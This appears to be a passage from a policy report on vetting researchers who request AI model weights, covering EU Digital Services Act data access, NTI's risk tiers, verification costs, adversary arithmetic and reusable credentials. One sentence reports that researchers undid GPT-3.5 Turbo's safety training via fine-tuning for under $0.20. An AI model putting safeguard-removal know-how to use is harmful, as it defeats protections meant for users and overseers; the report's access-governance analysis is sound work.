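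Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy favour established institutions. Their project included six interviews about existing access schemes, 15 more with experts, and a workshop. The warning is expert opinion rather than a count of wrongful refusals, though it is consistent with the gaps in the lists. Several interviewees wanted more flexible criteria.

Human judgement, which one interviewee preferred to automated checks, can correct some of this bias but also introduce its own. A reviewer can recognize a real college that is missing from a list, but may also trust a famous university more than an unfamiliar one in Ouagadougou just because they have heard of it. Carter and Butchello also ask for criteria that are transparent and consistently applied. A developer can meet these criteria and still use human judgement by publishing one list of accepted evidence for all applicants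 and letting a person decide whether an unusual document qualifies.

One interviewee said that some scientists may not want to identify themselves at all, because they fear that their research interests could make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. These scientists would never apply, so refusal figures would not include them.

### A complaint about arXiv

In *Open Letter*, published in April 2026, an independent researcher describes asking arXiv to reconsider its rule that first-time authors need an endorsement. In January, the researcher sent arXiv's support staff six questions about the rule and proposed letting newcomers submit papers provisionally for internal review. The researcher also disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. According to the letter, staff replied that "we cannot make exceptions", said they kept no list of potential endorsers beyond what was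 on the site, and closed the case within a week of the first message.

The complainant's letter argues that arXiv violated US disability law, but no court has ruled on the claim. According to the letter, somebody without contacts asked for another way in and did not get one. A single case can show that a route is missing, but not how many people are in the same position, whether the paper belonged on arXiv, or whether disabled researchers fail more often than others. A developer can act on it with little effort by giving at least one staff member the authority to accept different evidence.

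### How the European Union vets researchers

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request non-public data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must use the data to study "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. Some approved researchers can store the data they receive, as they could with model weights. But platforms are legally required to provide the data, while an AI developer can refuse any request for weights. The Act's safeguards also mainly protect personal data and trade secrets.

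#### The tests and who decides

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) describes the evidence that applicants need:

- Affiliation: each researcher confirms a link to a research organization, for example with an employment contract.
- Independence: each researcher declares that they have no commercial interests relevant to the project.
- Funding: the application names the funders, the amounts and the duration, and says whether the money has been awarded yet.

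Applicants must also justify the data they want, explain how they will protect it and promise to publish their results free of charge.

The decision is up to the regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, in the country where the platform has its main EU establishment. For most of the largest platforms, that regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own organization's country, but it only gives an initial assessment.

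Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide for applicants, requires them to demonstrate that they are independent, so disclosing a commercial interest is not enough. This would be the wrong test for weights, because it could exclude a security researcher at a start-up who has an excellent reason to examine a model. A developer should ask who funds the work, since the answer may reveal who could get hold of the weights, but it need not refuse people for working at a company.

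#### Researchers outside universities

According to the Irish guide, a "research organisation" may include a civil society organization that does scientific research mainly to support its public-interest mission, so civil-society researchers can qualify as vetted researchers. Someone with no affiliation to a research organisation cannot, but can ask a platform directly for publicly accessible data.

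Eligible non-profits may not know that the vetted route is open to them. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a conference talk by Katrin Weller, of the German institute GESIS, as saying that only researchers at academic institutions can apply. The regulator's guidance is less restrictive, but non-profit researchers will not bother to apply if they believe this summary.

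For public data, the platforms vet researchers themselves. Bruns reports in another conference post that X rejected about three-quarters of applications while TikTok approved about three-quarters. X and TikTok may attract different applicants, but the gap is large enough to suggest that an honest applicant's chances depend heavily on which platform reviews the application. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* found that application forms ranged from eight questions at Snap to 55 at Meta, and that some researchers reported being turned down for living outside the EU, although the law sets no such condition.

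#### Results since October 2025

The vetted route opened in late October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. By 16 September they had not approved any, according to Weller's talk. Many applications were still under review, so the lack of approvals doesn't mean that regulators found every applicant unsuitable.

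An affiliation check can exclude researchers who plainly have an affiliation. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes an application for TikTok data on paid political content by two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities. They applied on the day the portal opened and were refused on 19 February 2026 for failing five of the seven conditions, including affiliation. They were full-time university staff but could not prove it because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority.

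A translation would have solved that problem but not the other four, which concerned independence, data security, the justification for the data, and plans for publication. Irish law lets the regulator ask for more information before it decides, under an amendment reproduced in the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009). When the problem is as simple as a contract in the wrong language, a request would take far less work than a refusal and a new application.

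Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, yet they treated the application like one for a research grant. They now advise researchers to prepare it with their university's lawyers, data-protection officer and security staff. A five-person non-profit rarely has any of these, so a demanding procedure can favour large institutions even when the eligibility rules do not.

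The timetable also disadvantages researchers who change jobs. Regulators have 80 working days (about four months) to decide, and can extend this if they give reasons. Under the Irish guide, a researcher who joins an approved team later needs a new application, so a postdoctoral researcher on a one-year contract could spend a third of it waiting.

### Does it matter if outsiders are excluded?

The argument for admitting more people is that anyone turned away might have found a fault. Andres Freund discovered the XZ Utils backdoor while investigating slow logins, and no committee had chosen him to inspect the software. He would have passed an employer check because he worked for Microsoft, but he could not have described his investigation in advance. A developer that admits only people with a recognized employer and a detailed plan will probably miss some discoveries of this kind.

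Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that open weights are one of the main ways for the Global South to build its own AI capacity, because few countries outside the richest have the computing power to train advanced models. Gomes cites research that found public cloud computing regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialized chips that AI needs. If developers restrict weights without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unmonitored tools, foreign suppliers and illicit channels.

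The evidence for this last step is indirect. Much of it concerns smuggled AI chips and employees who use forbidden chatbots, not researchers whom a developer has refused. The argument also assumes that refused researchers have an alternative. If they can download a comparable model elsewhere, vetting was already achieving little. If no comparable model exists, most honest researchers will go without one, and their research will not get done.

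Feldman and colleagues see little need for unaffiliated people to have the most dangerous biological AI tools. This is persuasive for a tool that helps design pathogens, because anybody with a legitimate reason to test its output needs a laboratory with biosafety oversight, and such laboratories belong to institutions. The argument is weaker for a language model, because an interpretability researcher needs only computing power, and small non-profits do a good deal of AI safety research.

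In the earlier example of 10,000 requesters, ten of them adversaries, suppose that one honest requester in ten has no recognized affiliation. A strict affiliation rule would refuse about 1,000 honest people and stop only the adversaries who could not steal or buy an institutional address, or get one by enrolling. Refusing that many honest people may be justified for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties, but hardly for one slightly better than models that are already freely available.

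### Remedies and their weaknesses

#### A host institution

Sponsorship by a university would give an unaffiliated researcher the supervision they lack, but it depends on having contacts, the same problem the arXiv complainant had. Sponsoring universities also take on work and legal risk for little benefit. A developer could pay a few universities or national academies to consider applications from strangers. It should pay them for each review, whatever the outcome, because a fee for each approval would encourage them to approve too many people.

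#### Alternative evidence

For lower-risk tools, Carter and Butchello would accept membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation of an affiliation. For higher-risk tools, they suggest publications, conference participation, funding documents, and contact with someone else who knows the project. Alternative evidence works best when it supports the same claim as the missing document. For example, Hallström's last employer can confirm her dates of employment, and her next employer can confirm the contract.

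An independent researcher has no affiliation to prove, so the developer has to replace what an affiliation would have provided. The substitutes might be a verified identity, two former collaborators who answer questions about the person's work, and a secure place to keep the weights, which is often the hardest of the three to supply from a home office.

Developers should also accept documents in any language and handle the translation themselves, since software can now do this in seconds. A person should check the translation when the decision depends on a particular phrase.

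#### Interviews

A half-hour call costs about $25 in staff time at $50 an hour. It gives someone without a famous employer a chance to show that they understand the research. But calls favour fluent English speakers with a good internet connection, and a confident talker can seem more competent than they are. Asking everyone the same core questions, offering an interpreter or letting people answer partly in writing would help. An interview is no better than a publication list at predicting whether somebody will leak the weights.

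#### Reasons and appeals

The EU rules require regulators to explain a refusal, so the Dutch team knew which five points to work on. The person whom UNI's developers rejected within hours got no explanation and so didn't know what to correct. Reasons are most useful when the applicant can also appeal to someone who did not make the first decision and who can ask for one more document.

Appeals also reveal mistaken refusals, but only for applicants who persist. A developer could learn more by having a second reviewer reconsider a random sample of refusals. If six out of 30 were wrong, the best estimate of the error rate among all refusals would be 20%, though a sample that small would be consistent with anything from about 8% to 39%. Comparing error rates by region would require larger samples.

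#### Paid reviewers in the region

A reviewer in Dakar may know at once that a small institute is real, read its website in French and call it during its office hours. ROR already uses local knowledge to improve its registry, working with the Africa PID Alliance, a Japanese science-policy institute and the National Library of Luxembourg (ROR, 2025). These partners help describe organizations but do not judge individuals, so their work supports only part of the case for local reviewers.

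Paying one reviewer in each of five regions $50 an hour for ten hours a week would cost a developer $2,500 a week, or just under $7 per request at Meta's early rate of 375 requests a week. In a small research community, the reviewer might be the applicant's friend or rival, or might face pressure from a government that wanted the weights. It would be safer for regional reviewers to check facts and declare conflicts of interest, and for someone else to make the decision.

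#### Hosted access

Hosted access is the quickest remedy for many excluded researchers, and sometimes it suits them better than having the weights. Carter and Butchello point out that an open model may not be accessible, because people need computing power and technical skill to run it. An API supplies the computing power, and the developer can accept weaker evidence from applicants for API access than for a download. Gomes objects that users then depend on a foreign company, which can raise its prices, withdraw the model or see their data. Free or subsidized access would solve only the problem of price.

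### Which research still needs the weights?

Hosted access is enough for most tests of a model's behaviour and can support some research on removing safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues, who undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training through OpenAI's API with ten training examples, for less than $0.20.

An ordinary API is too limited for interpretability research. It is also too limited for research on safeguards meant to survive any modification of the weights, because it allows only the changes its provider offers. Researchers could often do both kinds of work in a protected environment instead of on a downloaded copy.

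Researchers most clearly need to download a model when they cannot do their work on someone else's machines. The law may bar a hospital from sending patient records to an outside provider, and a team that studies how a model runs on cheap local hardware has to run it there. Long-term replication also calls for a download, because a provider may alter or retire a hosted model before other scientists can repeat an experiment. Honest requesters who have one of these needs but no recognized affiliation have the strongest claim to a reviewer's time.

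## How could checks be combined for thousands of applicants, and at what cost?

A reviewer who spends half an hour on a researcher without a recognized employer has less time to investigate a possible front organization. A programme with thousands of requesters therefore has to decide who gets which checks. It can base that decision on how dangerous the model is, whether the requester wants a download or only hosted access, and how much doubt remains after the early checks.

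### NTI's four risk levels

The framework by Carter and Butchello, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published in January 2026, is based on how dangerous the model is and the form of access. It sorts biological AI tools into four levels by how much they could help someone cause harm. A tool may belong at a higher level if its developers trained it on new experimental data, if it can produce working designs very unlike those in nature, or if it works across many kinds of organism.

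| Level | Example | Who can have the full model | Who can use an API | Checks added for the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone | None |
| 2, low | Broad model of protein or genome sequences, not validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone | Working email address or phone number; affiliation with a relevant institution or group |
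| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that escape existing immunity | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users | Call or government identity document; evidence of belonging to the scientific community; safety training, if available |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason | Project plans, checked through funding documents, institutional support or a colleague who knows the work |

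The checks are cumulative, so someone who wants the full model at level 4 must also meet the requirements for levels 2 and 3. Someone who wants only API access must meet the conditions for the full model one level down. Licence terms also get stricter as risk increases. Recipients of a level 2 model can pass it on to other identifiable, legitimate users, so in effect every recipient also vets users. Recipients at levels 3 and 4 cannot share their models.

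Carter and Butchello offer these checks as guidance, and a developer releasing weights would need to add to them. Level 4 covers whether a project requires the tool, but not whether it requires a download. Apart from the training and the licence, the checks do little to address conduct. DNA suppliers go further for their most sensitive orders and often ask for a biosafety officer's signature. A lighter standard may be reasonable for a biological tool, because its user still needs a laboratory to make anything. It would be harder to defend for a model that could carry out a cyberattack by itself.

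#### Who would do the work?

Carter and Butchello say developers need extra resources and continuing support to run the checks at levels 3 and 4. In their case studies, staff at US national laboratories were confident that they had the people, computers and lawyers to manage access, but a small international organization worried about the time needed to verify each user and the cost of legal advice. University laboratories are often in the same position as the small organization.

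Academic laboratories may also have little reason to attempt a managed release. A University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees writes in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that these committees reward open code and open weights, and that most would not value a managed release as highly. The academic also doubts that laboratories can afford to host a tool for years.

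A shared platform could spare each laboratory from training its own reviewers. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist writing for NTI, says NTI next plans to define the risk tiers more clearly and work with partners on a demonstration platform. CEPI, an international organization that funds vaccine development, is designing similar tiers for its own AI platform. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, want clear, objective criteria that CEPI sets in advance. But participants in its consultations wanted decisions about applicants' legitimacy to depend on local context.

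A programme can do both if it requires everyone to prove the same claims but accepts different documents as proof. Carter and colleagues recommend this approach for DNA suppliers, because researchers in some countries can easily produce a government licence for their work, while researchers elsewhere have none.

### The checks side by side

In the table, M marks a measured figure, P a published price and E an estimate. Most of the estimates assume that staff cost $50 an hour.

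| Check | What it supports | Cost per applicant | Delay | Main fraud | Main wrongful exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional email | Control of a mailbox | $0.25, or about $12.50 if staff look up the institution (E) | Minutes to days (E) | Stolen or falsely obtained account | People without a listed employer |
| Federated login | Current status and role | About $0.25, plus setup (E) | Minutes (E) | Owner approves a login for someone else | Institutions outside login federations |
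| Signing official | Employment; the university's responsibility | $7 for the developer, $67 for the university (E) | Up to four months for most surveyed dbGaP users, including committee review (M) | Complicit or invented institution | Independent and junior researchers |
| ORCID and publications | Relevant research, if the record is really the requester's | $9 (E) | Days (E) | Bought authorship or a borrowed record | Beginners and people changing fields |
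| Commercial identity check | Name and face match a document | $1.60 to $5 (E) | Minutes, or days after a failure (E) | Forged document or lent identity | People without an accepted document; four of five products refused 10.5% to 15.8% of honest people (M) |
| Two peer vouchers | Skill and past conduct | $6 for the developer, $33 for the vouchers (E) | One to four weeks (E) | Deceived or dishonest voucher | Newcomers without contacts |
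| Online search for the person and institution | Public records agree with the request | $14.04 by hand, $1.18 with AI (M) | 15.6 or 2.5 minutes of work (M) | Look-alike institution or well-built front | People with little online presence |
| Visit to the organization | Staff and storage exist | $1,500 (E) | Weeks (E) | Working front with real staff | Groups without shared premises |
| Federal background investigation | History, finances and contacts | $455 or $5,890 (P) | 197 or 243 days on average (M) | Adversary with a clean record | Nearly all foreign citizens |

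The search costs that Acelas and colleagues measured leave out any further contact with the customer, which can cost much more than the search. They cite earlier work that put the cost of checking a customer's legitimacy at £0.95 for an average gene-length DNA order, but £73 for an order that screening software had flagged. Hurrying the reviewers is a poor way to save money, because the answers their human experts had written after about five minutes were almost always incomplete.

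### Ten adversaries among 5,000 applicants

Suppose 5,000 people request a model and ten of them are malicious. A check that catches 80% of malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of honest ones would stop eight of the ten, admit the other two, and refuse about 250 of the 4,990 honest applicants. Only eight of the roughly 258 refusals, or about 3%, would be correct.

The share of refusals that are correct depends heavily on how many applicants are malicious, which no developer knows. It would be about 25% with 100 adversaries among the 5,000 applicants, but about 0.3% with only one. With ten, a developer that wanted at least half of its refusals to be correct could wrongly refuse no more than eight honest applicants, or 0.16%. None of the commercial identity products that Fatima and colleagues tested came close to that rate on a first attempt.

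A failed check is therefore weak evidence against an applicant, even when the check is fairly accurate. It is better used as a reason to look for other evidence. If a passport scan fails, a reviewer can ask the applicant's university to confirm their identity before deciding.

#### Adding more checks

If checks work independently, the expected number of malicious applicants who pass all of them is

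M · ∏(1 − dᵢ)

where M is the number of malicious applicants and dᵢ is the share that check *i* catches. The symbol ∏ means that the terms for all the checks are multiplied together. With ten adversaries and three checks that each catch 80%, the result is 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.08.

Wrongful refusals add up in the same way. If each check wrongly refuses a share fᵢ of the H honest applicants, and failing any one check means refusal, the checks together refuse H · (1 − ∏(1 − fᵢ)) of them.

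| Independent checks, each catching 80% and wrongly refusing 5% | Adversaries admitted | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 250 |
| Two | 0.4 | 487 |
| Three | 0.08 | 712 |

The third check stops an average of about 0.33 adversaries and turns away another 225 honest people. That tradeoff might be acceptable for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties. For most other models, the developer should let applicants who fail one check offer different evidence instead, although each alternative also gives adversaries another way to gain access.

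#### One stolen mailbox

The formula fails when one trick gets an adversary past several checks. Suppose two of the ten adversaries have taken over real researchers' mailboxes. They open the confirmation link the developer emails, reset the ORCID password by email when asked to sign in, and answer written questions about the research with help from the researcher's papers and a chatbot.

If the other eight adversaries fail all three checks, each check still catches 80%, but the three together also catch only 80%. Two adversaries get in, 25 times as many as the formula predicts. To get the right answer, the developer would have to use the share that each check catches among the adversaries who passed the earlier ones, which is zero for the ORCID sign-in and the written questions.

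An additional check would help much more if it did not depend on the researcher's email account. The developer could call the researcher's department on a number from the university's website, or compare the applicant's face with a passport in the researcher's name. Someone who had stolen the account would then also need to deceive a colleague or obtain a convincing passport.

Checks that use separate evidence can still all miss the same kind of adversary. The next table shows the effect with invented catch rates, assuming that the checks are independent within each group.

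| Adversary | Number | Caught by login | Caught by identity check | Caught by research review | Expected to get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonator | 4 | 80% | 90% | 80% | 0.02 |
| Lone actor with false credentials | 3 | 80% | 10% | 80% | 0.11 |
| Front organization | 1 | 30% | 0% | 30% | 0.49 |
| Genuine researcher who intends to leak | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |

About 2.6 adversaries get through. Putting only the average catch rates (59%, 39% and 59%) into the formula would give an estimate of 1.0. Nearly all of these adversaries are genuine researchers or front organizations, so a stricter identity check would hardly change the total. The developer would gain more from visiting unfamiliar organizations, asking people who vouch for applicants about the applicants' conduct, or keeping the weights in a protected environment.

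### Reviewing everyone or only the doubtful cases

DNA suppliers keep costs down by letting software clear most orders. According to RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union*, most orders pass without delay, while manual review can delay the rest. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) reports that the screening system SecureDNA cleared over 99% of the sequences in a test on more than 67 million base pairs, the units in which DNA is measured. But according to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*, many people who commented on US screening guidance named manual review of false alarms as the greatest cost, because it needs expert staff.

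A developer should expect to review far more than 1% of requests by hand. Since all applicants want the same file, the developer has to choose which requests to review based on doubts about the person or institution, and many honest applicants will give it reason for doubt.

A full review might take 90 minutes of staff time: 30 for a call, 20 to judge whether the research needs the weights, 15 to look up the institution, 10 for publications, 7 for vouchers, 5 for the university's signature, and an average of 3 for failed identity checks and other problems. At $50 an hour, this costs $75, similar in magnitude to the £73 for a flagged DNA order.

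In a staged review, software would instead collect the evidence on each applicant, and a person would spend five minutes reading it. Only doubtful requests and a random 2% of the others would then get the full review.

| Approach for 5,000 requests | Full reviews | Staff hours | Staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everyone fully | 5,000 | 7,500 | $375,000 |
| Escalate half | 2,550 | 4,240 | $212,000 |
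| Escalate a quarter | 1,325 | 2,400 | $120,000 |
| Escalate a tenth | 590 | 1,300 | $65,000 |

These figures are estimates, and they leave out suppliers' fees and the time spent by universities and the people who vouch for applicants. At Meta's early rate of 375 requests a week, 5,000 requests would arrive in about 13 weeks. Fully reviewing every applicant would take 14 full-time staff over that period, while escalating a quarter of them would take four or five.

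#### What staged review gives up

Some adversaries will look unremarkable and never reach the full review. Suppose the early checks escalate nine of the ten adversaries and a quarter of honest applicants, and the full review again catches 80% and wrongly refuses 5%. Leaving aside the random sample, the programme would admit 2.8 adversaries instead of two, but it would refuse about 62 honest people instead of 250. Wrongful refusals would probably be higher, since doubtful cases are harder to judge. If the full review wrongly refused 10% of the honest applicants it saw, the total would be about 125.

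That is a good trade-off for many models, but not for one that could help someone cause mass casualties. For such a model, the developer should review every applicant fully and keep the number of recipients small. For other models, the random sample is useful because it shows how often the early checks clear people a full review would have refused. A sample of 75 applicants would reveal a common mistake but would almost certainly miss a lone adversary among thousands.

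Escalation rules also need care. Carter and colleagues report that researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses even when they work at well-established universities. Escalating every request from a personal address would delay these researchers more than others, though that is better than refusing them. Acelas and colleagues also expect longer reviews for people with little online presence, including early-career researchers and staff of institutions that are hard to find online. A developer could set a deadline for escalated requests and publish waiting times by region, so that requests are not quietly refused through delay.

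Clear instructions save time for both reviewers and applicants. About 40% of the errors that Acelas and colleagues examined happened because reviewers or AI models departed from the decision criteria, often in the same few situations. Worked examples of those situations should prevent many of these errors. Applicants also need to know what to write. DNA suppliers told Carter and colleagues that customers often describe their intended use as "research purposes". Asking applicants on the form which experiment requires the weights, and why an API would not be enough, could save reviewers from having to write back.

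### Credentials that researchers can reuse

Reviewers spend much of their time rechecking facts that another organization has already checked. The Passport standard from the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH) lets organizations share such findings in a form that software can verify. Each Passport contains "visas", digitally signed statements about one person. The table shows how the five standard visa types could apply to Marta Hallström, the hypothetical postdoctoral researcher.

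| Visa | What it could state | Who could stand behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation and role | Hallström works at her university as a researcher | The university's computer system or a signing official |
| Researcher status | She meets a published definition of a genuine researcher | A signing official |
| Accepted terms | She has agreed to the rules for using the weights | Hallström herself |
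| Controlled access | She can download a particular model | The developer's review committee |
| Linked identities | Her university account and developer account belong to the same person | A login service that has seen her sign in to both |

A visa names the organization behind it and can state whether the claim came from the researcher, a peer, a computer system, a signing official or an access committee. This lets a developer accept a claim about Hallström's job from a signing official but reject the same claim from Hallström herself. If the label is missing, software has to treat the authority as unknown.

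*GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions* (Voisin, Linden and colleagues, 2021) describes working versions in Europe and North America. By then, a European genetic archive could deliver visas on behalf of 1,349 data-access committees. NIH's login service, the Researcher Auth Service, collects dbGaP's approvals and passes them to other research platforms. NIH's *Researcher Auth Service (RAS) Project Service Offerings* lists separate functions for issuing and revoking tokens, the digital passes that give software access.

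NIH's service saves researchers from proving who they are on every platform, but a committee still has to approve their requests for data. Developers could divide the work similarly. A person's identity rarely changes, so one good check could cover several models for several years. Their job can change at any time, so the developer should confirm it at each download. Someone who needs the weights of one model may not need those of another, so a reviewer has to judge need for each request.

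The time a reusable credential saves depends on how often the same people apply again. dbGaP receives about four requests a year from each investigator. If requests for weights followed the same pattern, 5,000 requests would come from 1,250 people. Staged review of all 5,000, with a quarter escalated, would take 2,400 hours. Checking each person once would take about 600 hours, and spending ten minutes reviewing the need for access in each of the 3,750 later requests would take another 625, roughly halving the work. For a single model that people request once, a reusable credential would save nothing unless another organization had already issued it.

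#### The risks of reuse

Shared approvals spread mistakes, as shared exclusion lists do. They also make a researcher's login a more attractive target for theft, because it could unlock several developers' models. Voisin and colleagues add that the technical standard doesn't determine which issuers deserve trust. A valid signature proves that an organization made a statement, but the organization may have checked very little.

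SecureDNA limits this risk with narrower approvals. Its exemption tokens let an authorized laboratory order hazardous sequences without a new review, but only those listed on the token. The researcher must also have a hardware security key. A developer could similarly list the approved models on each credential and require a physical key for every download.

### Renewal and job changes

GA4GH's visas expire, and an approval can depend on another visa. Hallström's permission to download a model could be valid only while her university confirms that she works there. If she left, the university would stop confirming it, and the developer's software would block her next download even if nobody noticed the move. This is more reliable than having a reviewer search occasionally. One mistake Acelas and colleagues found was a failure to notice that a researcher had changed institutions.

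The system can respond only as quickly as the university updates its records, and a rule this strict would also cut off honest people between jobs. A developer could suspend their downloads instead of cancelling their approval. Once Hallström had a new post, she would log in through her new university, which would have to accept responsibility for the weights. A reviewer would then need to check her new employer and storage, but not her passport or earlier papers.

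Annual renewal could be mostly automatic. Recipients would log in, confirm where they keep the weights and who can use them, and report any new employer or funder. If 4,900 people renewed and one in five needed 15 minutes of staff time, the work would take 245 hours and cost about $12,000 a year. Renewal would remind careful people to remove old copies and accounts, but someone who had already leaked the weights could give false answers.

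#### Revocation after a download

Under the GA4GH standard, an expired visa prevents new access, and systems that rely on it should begin removing existing access soon afterwards. This works when the data stay on a controlled computer. Voisin and colleagues acknowledge that once a user has downloaded data, the organization responsible for them may have only a contract to rely on. They prefer to bring the researcher's analysis to the data instead.

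Revoking access to weights can cut the recipient off from updates, future models and any hosted services they still use. It can also require them to delete the file and give the developer grounds for legal action if they keep using it. These consequences give researchers who expect to need the developer's next model a reason to comply, but they do little to deter an adversary who wanted only this one.

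A university can sign a statement that a former employee has deleted the weights, but its staff can inspect only the computers they know about, and a copy on a private drive would still work. If a developer thinks it may later need to withdraw a model, it should offer a protected environment from the start, because recipients who already have the file don't need that environment to run the model.
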